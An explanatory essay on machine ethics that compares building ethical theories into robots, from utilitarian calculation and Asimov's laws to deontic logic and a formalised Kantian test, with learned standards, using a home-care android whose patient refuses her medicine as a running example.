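# Engineering ethics into androids: following ethical theories or meeting standards for a task

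## The question Wallach and Allen put to android designers

An android is a robot built to look and act like a human. Anyone who builds one to work among people, in a hospital ward or a private home, has to decide how it should behave when its actions could injure someone, expose a secret or override a person's wishes. In 2005 Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University, asked what part ethical theory should play in that decision. A designer can choose a theory of right and wrong first and build the machine to apply it, or build and train the machine until it behaves acceptably and leave open whether any theory describes the result. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give computers and robots some ability to make moral decisions, still sort designs by this choice.

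### How the question arose

Allen came to the subject from outside ethics. He told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had worked mostly on animal cognition and had studied some artificial intelligence, so he recruited an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, to write with him. Allen first asked a technical question, whether a machine could compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory recommends. In 2000 he, Varner and Jason Zinser published an article that introduced the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA), which here means a machine designed to act as a moral agent would, whether or not it has a mind. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, credit the two approaches to that article and to a 1991 article by the computer scientist James Gips.

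The question now applied to androids too. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro was modelling robots on real people. According to Scientific American's *Android Science*, he cast the first from the body of his four-year-old daughter, and it moved jerkily because it had few motors to drive its joints. Ishiguro and his colleague Karl MacDorman wanted to use such machines to study human beings. "What we're really studying is ourselves," MacDorman said in *Android science exploring uncanny valley* (2006).

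Researchers in the new field of "android science" met for a workshop in Stresa, Italy, on 25 and 26 July 2005. Goertzel's *Android science conference* (2005), a mailing-list message, contains the call for papers. The organisers defined an android as a machine that looks and behaves like a human and can sustain natural relationships with people. They expected people to treat such a machine as human even while knowing it was not, because people's responses to it would be largely subconscious. The topics they invited included empathy, cultural norms, androids working alongside people as peers, and ethics. If the organisers were right about those responses, ethics was hard to avoid, because people who react to a machine as they would to a person will probably also hold it to some of the same expectations.

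Wallach and Allen presented an early version of their paper at Stresa. With Iva Smit, an independent consultant, they then took it to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's symposium on machine ethics that autumn. AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers for the event, including one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, one on deontological machine ethics and one on mechanising deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. Wallach, Allen and Smit set out what each approach could offer and what problems it would face, without backing any single theory. The journal *AI & Society* printed their full paper in 2008.

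### A refused dose of medicine

Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article on Wallach's work, describes a robot caregiver whose elderly patient refuses to take a medicine. Suppose the robot is an android in the home of a woman in her eighties who lives alone. Every morning it brings her a tablet for her blood pressure, and one morning she says no. The android could ask again, explain what the tablet is for, let the matter drop, or call her nurse or her daughter. If it presses her too hard, it interferes with her right to decide what goes into her body. If it gives up at once, she may come to harm, and if it calls her daughter, it may break a confidence. This choice is less dramatic than the runaway trolley cases in ethics textbooks, but it is a moral choice as Wallach and colleagues define one, because consideration for its effects on others influences it.

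The designers of such a robot can anticipate a refusal. They might program the android to wait half an hour, ask once more, and ring the nurse after a second refusal. Any moral judgement in this routine is the designers' own. Wallach uses the term *operational morality* for acceptable behaviour that designers fix in advance for situations they foresee.

Now suppose the woman explains that the tablets make her dizzy, that she fell last night, and that she does not want her daughter to know. The designers may not have thought of that combination, and the routine for a second refusal may be the wrong response to it. To handle it well, the android would need *functional morality*, its own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations that its designers did not foresee.

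According to Yale Scientific, Wallach places machines on two scales. Autonomy is what a machine has the power to do, and sensitivity is the range of inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat senses temperature and can switch on a furnace. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) expects that as both increase, machines will have more possible courses of action than designers could settle in advance. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) adds that companies build complex machines with hundreds of engineers, in separate teams making separate modules, so sometimes no single person or group fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs.

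This argument supports functional morality only for machines that face situations their designers did not foresee. An android that only carries tablets and calls a nurse could perhaps manage with operational morality. Wallach accepts this for simple systems in limited settings. His case depends on his expectation that manufacturers will want to sell robots for a much wider range of work. The alternative he gives in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* is to stop that expansion.

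### The two approaches

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen define a top-down approach as one that starts from an already specified ethical theory. The designer works out what a computer would need to follow the theory and uses that analysis to guide the design of the algorithms and subsystems. Their examples range from the Ten Commandments to the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots.

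Philosophers usually propose theories from three families for the job. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on its results. In its best-known form, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the right act is the one that brings the greatest happiness overall. According to deontology, whether an act is right depends on whether it keeps to certain duties or rules, such as Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. According to virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, the right act is what a person of good character would do, and people acquire such a character through practice.

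A bottom-up approach aims at goals or standards that designers need not state in terms of a theory. A standard is a measure of acceptable behaviour on a task. The designers borrow their methods from evolution, child development or learning. The machine tries out courses of action, receives a reward for the praiseworthy ones, and changes in response. For the home-care android, they might simulate thousands of refusals, reward the responses that experienced nurses approve of, and stop when the nurses accept nearly all of the android's responses, which it produces without looking up a principle.

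Wallach and colleagues allow the designer of a bottom-up system to use an ethical theory to specify the task, so long as the theory does not also dictate the control structure, the part of the system that determines how it selects its actions. Suppose the nurses score each simulated response for total well-being. Their marking scheme would be utilitarian, but the android would still be a bottom-up machine because it need not calculate well-being itself. A bottom-up design can therefore use a theory to help judge the machine's decisions, but only a top-down design uses one to shape how the machine makes them.

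Wallach does not always classify standards the same way. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, he lists them with rules and theories as top-down guides to a system's design. In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) calls them bottom-up because they do not necessarily specify the control architecture. That explanation is more useful than either list, because it implies that a standard is top-down if designers write it into the control architecture and bottom-up if they use it only to judge performance. Virtue ethics is hard to classify for a similar reason. Wallach and colleagues include the virtues among the top-down theories that scholars have considered implementing, but Wallach also suggests that Aristotle's cultivation of character through experience resembles a bottom-up process.

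The phrase "top-down" is a further source of confusion, because engineers use it to mean breaking a large task into smaller ones until each is simple enough to assign to a component. For the morning medicine round, these might be recognising the woman, picking the right tablet, understanding her answer and choosing what to do next, and dividing the work this way involves no ethical theory. To engineers, "bottom-up" means assembling components and adjusting them until the whole works, and Wallach observes that they typically use both methods on a single machine. So a team could divide the medicine round top-down, in the engineers' sense, and then train the component that chooses what to do next without consulting any theory, which would make its moral design bottom-up. Wallach, Franklin and Allen combine the two senses when they define a top-down approach as one that starts with an ethical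 theory, which makes it top-down in the ethical sense, and then analyses the theory's requirements in the engineers' manner.

Wallach and colleagues call the division helpful "although somewhat simplistic". They expect sophisticated machines will eventually need a hybrid approach that combines stated principles with learned responses. In many settings, they expect machines will also need supra-rational faculties, their name for capacities beyond reasoning, such as emotion and social skill.

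### Acting as a moral agent would

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified machines differently during the same years. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has good or bad effects on people. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves ethically because its designers built it to be safe and reliable, but it contains no representation of ethics. One example is a cash machine that pays out the right sum, as honesty requires. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and acts on them. A *full ethical agent* does this and also has qualities people ordinarily attribute to one another, including consciousness, intentions and free will.

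Moor's implicit and explicit agents often coincide with operational and functional morality, but Moor's distinction concerns what the machine represents, while Wallach's concerns whether it can cope with situations that nobody planned for. An android could carry an explicit list of duties and apply it only to the dozen kinds of refusal its programmers had specified. Another could respond sensibly to the woman's story about her fall because of its training, without storing any principle that an engineer could identify. Bottom-up designers hope to build the second kind of android, and it is unclear whether it counts as an explicit ethical agent.

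In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach state that their principal aim is to design artificial agents that "act as if they are moral agents". They did not try to build a full ethical agent, and they set aside the question of whether a machine could ever be one. One reason is that philosophers usually tie real moral agency to sentience and free will, and the dispute over whether a machine could have these shows no sign of ending. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, the three report that they disagree about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind, but that people on either side can still work on making machines behave acceptably.

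The other reason is practical. An autonomous robot that unknowingly hurts someone may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but Allen and colleagues point out that this does little to protect the people it could hurt. Wallach argues that even if the sceptics are right that robots can never be true moral decision-makers, designers still have to build in some aspects of moral decision-making to prevent harm. A reviewer of Wallach and Allen's later book *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* approved of this lower standard, because requiring full conscious agency would exclude artificial moral agents from the start.

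This is a reasonable way to start an engineering project, but it assumes that whatever inner states a machine lacks will not make it behave worse. The philosopher Steve Torrance, whose argument Wallach and colleagues discuss, doubts this for humanlike robots, since he thinks they are unlikely to be sentient and will therefore lack a kind of rationality that depends on empathy. Allen and colleagues think we can learn how closely a machine without emotions or consciousness can approximate ethical behaviour only by trying to build one.

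### The acceptance condition

The project rests on the acceptance condition, the claim that people will accept androids only if androids respect human norms and values. Allen and colleagues come closest to this claim in *Why Machine Ethics?*, where they write that if people are to trust machines that work away from their designers and owners, "we must be confident that their behavior satisfies appropriate norms". They add that this means more than traditional product safety. Wallach thinks, more specifically, that social acceptance will depend on trust that such machines will not misuse the information they hold or abuse their understanding of people's mental states. For example, an android that knows a woman has fallen and that she is ashamed of it has both kinds of knowledge.

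As stated, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. An android could respect every relevant norm and people might still refuse to have it in the house, because it costs too much or because its face unsettles them. The condition is also a prediction, whereas the remark in *Why Machine Ethics?* is closer to advice, since it says what people would need before their trust was justified. People can trust an android without good grounds. If buyers took happily to a charming android that wears down its user's refusals every morning, the prediction would be false but the advice would still be sound. Only evidence about how people respond to androids can show whether the prediction is true.

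The condition also does not specify whose norms and values an android must respect. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree a good deal about moral matters, and Wallach notes that a robot's values are largely those of the engineers who design it or the companies they work for. In the case of the refused tablet, the woman wants her fall kept secret, her daughter would want to hear about it, and the manufacturer may prefer whatever carries the least risk of a lawsuit.

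## Building in an ethical theory by calculating consequences

### What a theory offers a designer

Starting from a theory is attractive mainly because it covers cases nobody has listed. A theory that applies to every choice would apply to the refusal that the home-care android's designers did not foresee. Wallach and Allen argue in *Moral Machines* that if designers could state the right principles explicitly, a machine would only have to compute whether its actions complied with them. Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested in a 2000 article that such designs may also be safer than others, because the theory sets an ideal that governs what the machine does.

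A theory also gives people something to inspect. In *Robot Be Good*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2010) want robots to be able to cite a principle when asked to justify an action. They call this essential if people are to feel comfortable with robots. If the android calls the nurse, the daughter could ask which considerations it weighed and identify the one she disputes.

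A poor theory would bring few of these benefits. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) set four tests for a good one in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. It should be consistent, so that no act is both right and wrong in the same circumstances, and complete, so that it covers any dilemma. People should be able to follow it in practice, and its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They began with the theory most obviously suited to computing.

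### Moral arithmetic in Jeremy

Their program, Jeremy, applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the version of Bentham's theory that scores each act by the net pleasure it is likely to produce, counting everyone affected equally. Bentham described the method as "moral arithmetic". In the Andersons' fullest version, the sum for each possible act is:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

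The sum includes everyone the act affects. Intensity ranges from 2 for great pleasure to −2 for great displeasure, duration might be measured in days, and probability is the chance that the person will feel that pleasure or displeasure. The act with the highest total is the right one, and acts that tie for it are equally right.

Suppose the woman intends to stop taking her tablets, and the android can either drop the matter or call the nurse against her wishes. The illustrative figures below list the two effects on the woman separately.

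| Effect | Let the matter drop | Call the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Woman has her wish respected or overridden | +1 × 1 day × 0.8 = +0.8 | −1 × 3 days × 0.8 = −2.4 |
| Woman falls ill | −2 × 30 days × 0.05 = −3.0 | −2 × 30 days × 0.01 = −0.6 |
| Daughter has to look after her | −1 × 30 days × 0.05 = −1.5 | −1 × 30 days × 0.01 = −0.3 |
| Total | −3.7 | −3.3 |

Calling the nurse has a slightly higher total. But if the chance of illness without the tablets is 4 per cent instead of 5, the total for letting the matter drop rises to −2.8 and the android should leave her alone. The preferred action changes at about 4.6 per cent, and a doctor probably could not estimate one patient's risk that precisely.

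Jeremy used a rougher method. Its user named each person affected and chose from five levels of pleasure and three of likelihood. The program converted each likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the pleasure level, and added up the results, ignoring duration. On this scale the 5 per cent and 1 per cent risks of illness would both become 0.2, so calling the nurse would no longer appear to reduce the risk. Letting the matter drop would score +0.2 and calling the nurse −1.4.

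Anderson and colleagues conclude that, given the data a person would need, machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better, because a machine can do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible act. Jeremy got all of its data from the user, and it evaluates outcomes without predicting them. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, had already separated these two tasks. He regarded evaluating outcomes as the ethical component of such a system, and thought it would be extremely difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of an action.

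Most ethicists also think the theory fails the test of agreement with intuition, because it can permit violating one person's rights to get a better total. The standard example is killing one person to save five. Similarly, suppose the android could crush the tablet into the woman's tea. She would be upset only if she found out, say −2 for three days at a probability of 0.1. With the lower risks of illness from the second column, the total is −1.5, which is better than the total for either honest option. Her right to decide what goes into her body affects this total only through the displeasure she might feel.

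Preference utilitarianism does better here because it counts whether people get what they want, and she doesn't want to be dosed in secret, even if she never finds out. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* defends this version, partly by arguing that machines need a formal theory and that formality forces us to discard many intuitions anyway. If the acceptance condition is true, anyone selling an android would probably want to keep the intuition against secret dosing. The Andersons kept their intuitions and moved on to theories with several duties, which they built into the programs W.D. and MedEthEx.

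### Machines that predict consequences

Jeremy's user supplied its predictions, but a robot that worked out consequences for itself would have to make its own. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes a design for such a robot in the home. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects linked by probabilities, represents the user's health. It combines readings from a wearable monitor with risk factors and symptoms to estimate, for instance, the chance that the user is having a stroke. Another network covers hazards such as wet floors and poisons. A third adds the robot's possible actions and gives each outcome a utility. Utilities range from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, and a temperature of 104°F might score −800.

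The last component treats all this as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with given probabilities. For each state the robot might enter, it works out which action has the highest expected utility, so the robot can plan a sequence of actions, which Jeremy could not do. Mopping the kitchen, for example, is a good idea only if the user is unlikely to walk through before the floor dries.

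The first Utilibot would measure vital signs, so Cloos did not yet have to quantify happiness. In the case of the refused tablet, though, the robot would consider the woman's blood pressure but not her shame, so it would have no reason to keep her secret. Cloos left pleasure and pain to a second version of the robot, and the welfare of a second person to a third version.

The Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues built and tested a much simpler machine, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014). Their small wheeled robot has a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that it runs before choosing each action. The paper's example is a robot and a person near a hole, with danger scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it stays safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it goes straight ahead,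 both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them but keeps the person out of the hole.

Their rule is that if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself, and otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. So it turns right. The rule depends only on outcomes, but unlike Bentham's arithmetic, it puts the person's safety before the robot's and never adds the two together. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for building robots this way. A simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to think how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. According to the article, such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, and its makers need not claim that it picks the right action all things considered.

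The robot's ordinary controller drives it, while the engine runs alongside and blocks actions it evaluates as bad. According to Robohub, "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical or not allowed under a technical standard such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

In the trials, other small robots played the humans and the hole was virtual. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot left its course and deflected the "human" in every run. When two "humans" approached the hole from the same distance, the robot rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. Winfield and colleagues describe one failed run in which the engine favoured neither "human", and the robot went after both and saved neither. They attribute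 the successes to noise, because small differences in starting position or timing sometimes led the robot to detect one danger first.

The team could have added a rule for breaking ties but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics and not on engineering. A utilitarian would probably find this too scrupulous, since saving either "human" is better than saving neither, and a coin toss could have decided which one to save. The team's caution makes more sense for a hospital ward, where the two might be a child and a ninety-year-old man.

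The perfect score with one "human" shows that the method can work in real time, but the robot relied on a tracking system to locate everything, a simulator running on a separate laptop, and a map that the researchers had programmed in advance. The engine also assumed that the "human" would keep moving in a straight line, and corrected itself by starting again every half second. A real person might stop suddenly or back away from the approaching robot. Winfield has kept the general approach. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, by Winfield and Vanderelst, again relies on internal simulation, whereas other designs verify statements in logic.

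### Which effects to count

Winfield's team could decide beforehand that nothing mattered except a few moving robots and a hole. Nobody can draw up such a list for a home. Calling the nurse affects the woman and her daughter, but it may also affect the patient the nurse was about to visit, and the woman may stop confiding in the android. Deciding which effects to consider is called the frame problem, after an older puzzle about how a program can tell what an action leaves unchanged. An android cannot know that an effect is negligible without considering it at least briefly, and there is no end to the effects it could consider. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, identifies the moral version of this problem as a reason why utilitarian and Kantian designs are hard to implement. Language models can now list plausible side effects of an action in seconds, which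 helps, but someone still has to decide where the list should stop.

Even a short list of actions can require a lot of computing. With 30 possible actions at each step, a robot has 900 sequences to compare after two steps and more than 24 million after five. It has even more to compare if a sequence can have more than one outcome.

Calculating consequences also requires information the android may not have. On one reading of utilitarianism, the right act is the one that will actually have the best results, which nobody can know in advance. The android may not even be able to determine whether the tablets caused the woman's fall. Cloos cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in 2002 that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because they lacked the perceptual subtlety to apply concepts such as "injury" and "harm". Software recognises injuries far better today, but that does not settle how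 many points to deduct for one.

A single scale also may not capture everything that matters. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which does not match most people's intuition. Comparing different people's distress makes this harder. The table above scores a day of distress at −1 for both the mother and the daughter, but no instrument could check that the two are equal.

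Cloos answers the objections about omniscience and endless calculation by saying that most utilitarians use utility as a criterion of what makes an act right, and do not require anyone to calculate it before every decision. A designer can therefore use a different procedure to choose actions, as long as it tends to produce good results. Cloos chose expected utility. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers discusses simplified models, as well as rules and constraints that let a robot assess a situation fast enough to act in real time.

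A rule of thumb against giving medicine in secret would stop the android from hiding it in the tea. A utilitarian could defend the rule by its results over many cases, even if it gives a worse total in a few. But an android that obeys the rule without checking is no longer calculating the consequences of that choice. Its designers have to predict which rules will work out well.

A designer can also limit how far ahead the machine predicts, as Winfield did, but the limit can determine which action it chooses. If the android counted only the first day of each effect in the table, letting the matter drop would score +0.65 and calling the nurse −0.83. It would leave the woman alone because most of the harm comes after that day.

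The most convincing reply is to limit the robot's job. Cloos proposed to start with one user, three household chores and a handful of medical emergencies. Anderson and Anderson observe that robots typically work in limited domains, where most ethicists would agree about many of the cases, and they would not let a machine decide on its own where ethicists disagree. A limited job also makes the necessary information easier to get. For the Andersons' medicine-reminder robot, a doctor enters the greatest harm that could follow from a missed medicine and how long that harm would take to occur. These limits make a consequentialist machine much more practical, but they also remove much of the reason to build in a theory, because a machine that meets only a dozen kinds of situation has little need for one that covers every situation.

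### Planning when theories disagree

Recent work on planning tries to avoid the single number. Kolker and colleagues address both uncertainty about what will happen and *moral uncertainty*, which is about which moral theory to follow. They extend the kind of model that Cloos used so that each theory has its own record of what matters. For utilitarianism this might be a number, and for an absolute rule against theft it might be a yes or a no. The people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, choose the theories and can rank some above others.

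To compare plans, the program judges each one in hindsight for every way it might turn out, using a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under a given theory, an outcome gives reason to regret a plan if another plan could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects when the choice was made. A reasonable gamble that fails therefore gives no reason for regret. The program adds up the probabilities of the regrettable outcomes, counting an outcome more than once if several objections apply to it. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the program selects the plan with the lowest one.

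They tested this on an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, but she may need it herself. In a small version of the problem, with a death scored at −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5. Waiting gives Hal a 16 per cent chance of survival and has an expected utility of −8.4. Utilitarianism therefore favours theft, while an absolute rule against stealing requires him to wait.

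In a longer version, with a decision every ten minutes, the program chose theft when Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally. The plan's non-acceptability was 0.109, probably because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay at home, and non-acceptability was zero. With an absolute rule against stealing added at equal rank, the program still chose theft, but non-acceptability rose to 0.237. With a rule that allowed theft if Hal paid compensation, he left the larger of two sums and non-acceptability was 0.147, though that run also ranked Carla's welfare below his.

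Kolker and colleagues describe another planner, by Ecoffet and Lehman, that settles disagreement between theories by a vote, weighted by how much confidence people have in each theory. A planner by Svegliato and colleagues instead pursues an ordinary goal subject to a moral principle, and sometimes finds no acceptable plan. The retrospective method selects the least objectionable plan available, which would suit an android at a bedside, where doing nothing also has consequences.

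Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory the program needs to grow exponentially, and they recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The case of the refused tablet might well be small enough. Someone would still have to supply the probabilities and decide how the woman's privacy ranks against her health. In Hal's case, changing the ranking alone changed the program's choice from stealing to waiting.

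## Building in an ethical theory by following rules and duties

Rules, such as the absolute ban on stealing in Hal's case, appeal to designers partly because a machine can often follow one by recognising what kind of act it is considering, without predicting the act's consequences. A rule can also protect a person whom the machine would sacrifice if it relied on a calculation, as a ban on secret dosing would protect the woman. The android's designers still have to find the right rules and decide what it should do when two of them conflict.

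### Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out three laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. Under the First Law, a robot must not hurt people or stand by while they come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

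"Runaround" (1942), the story in which the laws first appeared in print, is about a conflict that this ranking fails to settle. Two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. Under a strict ranking, the robot would keep going, since obedience comes before self-preservation. In Asimov's robots, however, the laws act more like forces of varying strength. The order was casual and therefore weak, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this robot because the robot was expensive. The danger increases as the robot approaches, so it circles the pool at the distance where the two forces balance. One of the men frees it by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law.

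In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about whether rules could control real machines. Clarke proposed programming a robot to recognise deadlock and then choose arbitrarily. This could also have helped Winfield's robot.

Other stories show problems that a coin toss would not fix. In "The Bicentennial Man", as Anderson and Anderson recount, bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The Second Law requires it to obey, and the First Law forbids it to defend itself if doing so would hurt them. In another story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people whatever they want to hear. In a third, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knowingly injured anyone.

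Few nurses would accept what the laws require when the woman refuses her tablet. Her "no" is an order, but the First Law overrides orders. If missing the tablet could harm her, the android would have to keep pressing her to take it or hide it in her tea. It could leave her alone only if "harm" included the distress of losing control over her own body. It would then have to weigh one harm against another, which is the kind of calculation that rules were supposed to avoid.

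Clarke tried to repair Asimov's laws by adding others that the stories seemed to imply. One requires a robot to perform the duties in its program, and another forbids it to help build any robot that is not subject to the laws. The longer list was harder to apply and still did not guarantee good behaviour. Clarke concludes that engineers cannot reliably constrain robots with a set of rules, and that the laws may be more useful as guidelines for people who design, test and maintain robots.

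Fiction is odd evidence for such a general conclusion. Asimov said that the laws contained just enough ambiguity to supply him with plots, so their failure in his stories is unsurprising. The stories show ways in which three very general laws can go wrong, but not how often a longer and more specific set would fail in a narrow job. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) draws the more modest lesson that nobody can guarantee timely and correct action in every situation, a limit that also applies to human nurses.

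### Checking a code by proof

Clarke thought that engineers who wanted real laws for robots would need a much more formal approach. Deontic logic, one such approach, adds symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" to ordinary logic and defines them in terms of one another. An act is forbidden if it is not permissible, and obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed writing a robot's ethical code in such a logic. A computer could then prove that the robot takes only permissible actions and performs all the obligatory ones, except where these conflict. The three researchers left others to decide what the code should contain.

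Suppose a care company's rules require its android to report every fall to the nurse and forbid it to share anything a patient wants kept private. Let R stand for reporting last night's fall, which the patient wants kept private. The first rule gives O(R), meaning that R is obligatory, and the second gives O(¬R), meaning that not doing R is obligatory. In standard deontic logic these contradict each other, so a program that checked the rules against likely situations could find the conflict before the android entered anyone's home. The company would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

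### Kant's test of universal law

Deontic logic applies rules that somebody has already chosen, whereas Kant offered a way to work out what the rules should be. His test is the first formulation of the categorical imperative, the principle from which he thought all duties followed. It permits people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is an action together with its purpose, as in "I will do this in order to achieve that." To test one, a person imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose acts in the same way, and looks for a contradiction. Unlike the Golden Rule, the test does not depend on whether the person would like to live in that world.

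Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable. For example, nobody could make a promise if the practice of promising had died out. This reading has trouble with murder, which doesn't depend on such a practice. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it.

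Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns the practical reading into a logic called Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). Earlier researchers had formalised parts of Kant's ethics, and in 2022 Singh tested a version of the universal law with the computer proof assistant Isabelle. Olson adds an explicit account of what it means for an action to cause its purpose.

The main example concerns Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She considers promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. In FULL, her maxim M has the action first and the purpose second:

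M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To universalise it, FULL replaces the names with variables. The result applies to every agent a₁ who has Karli's purpose, while Jan becomes "some agent" a₂:

UL(M) = ∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The test is then:

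Perm(M) ⇔ Γ, Wills(karli, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(karli, M) ⊬ ⊥

Here Γ is the program's background knowledge, and "⊬ ⊥" means that no contradiction follows. Karli may act on her maxim only if she can consistently will both the maxim and its universal version. The program needs three background facts to reach a verdict:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wants travel money: ∃a₁ [a₁ ≠ karli ∧ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁))]
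- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person money only if the other person believes it: Causes(Does(a₁, promise(a₂)), HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂))
- **B3.** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones: BelievesPromise(a₂, promise(a₂)) → ∀a₃, a₄ ¬Does(a₃, falsePromise(a₄))

The proof runs as follows.

1. By B1 and the universal law, somebody makes a false promise.
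2. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, such promises no longer get anyone money. In willing the universal law, Karli therefore wills ¬Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).
4. In willing her own maxim, she treats her false promise as a means of getting money, so she also wills Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).
5. In FULL, a rational agent cannot will something and its opposite. This is the contradiction, so M is impermissible, which Olson writes as Imp(M).

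The method's main attraction is that none of the three facts is a moral rule. The programmer describes how promises and money work, and the prohibition follows.

But B3 is too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own lie would destroy it, so her maxim defeats itself before anyone universalises it, and the proof succeeds without Kant's test. In a world that already contained one liar, even an honest promise to repay would fail the test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". B3 could then state that trust survives a few false promises but not a world full of them, which would make the proof depend on the universal law.

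Olson works through two more cases. Karli may not murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely, because if everyone did the same, someone who wanted the job would murder her. She also may not refuse ever to help others so that she has more leisure, because everyone needs help at some time to stay alive, and a person has to be alive to will anything. The first contradiction yields what Kant called a perfect duty, never to murder for that purpose. The second yields an imperfect duty, to help some people some of the time.

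Purposes also let FULL distinguish acts that look alike. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it. A simple rule against causing harm would need an exception for surgery.

### The choice of maxim

The home-care android could use the same method to test the maxim "I will hide the tablet in her tea in order to get her to take it." If every carer did this, patients would stop trusting their tea and hiding tablets in it would no longer work. The method therefore forbids this, even when the consequentialist calculation supports it. To reach this verdict, the program must be given the fact that patients accept drinks only when carers do not usually put medicine in them.

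The same act can also be described as "I will make her tea in order to lower her blood pressure." The program has no fact linking tea-making to mistrust, so it finds no contradiction. Olson gives an example in which Karli's murder of Jan is described as "Karli destroys a collection of cells" and may pass. FULL takes its maxims as given, and Olson calls this "a sincere limitation", because choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. The logic reduces how much moral intuition people must supply, but it may not eliminate the need for it.

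Missing knowledge is dangerous for a similar reason. The test forbids a maxim only when it leads to a contradiction, so a program with no information about trust would allow lying. Olson includes a cautious default, which treats a maxim as impermissible unless the program can prove it permissible. This helps when the program fails to complete a proof, but not when a proof succeeds only because somebody left out a fact.

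Kant's test may rule out the worst options, but the android still has to choose among the rest. Asking the woman again would still work if every carer did it, as would letting the matter drop to respect her wishes, so both maxims probably pass.

### Duties that can outweigh one another

The philosopher W.D. Ross thought that no single absolute principle was adequate for such choices. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article by the Andersons in Philosophy Now, uses the example of a promise. People should keep their promises, but if keeping one would cause great harm, the duty not to cause harm may override the duty to keep it.

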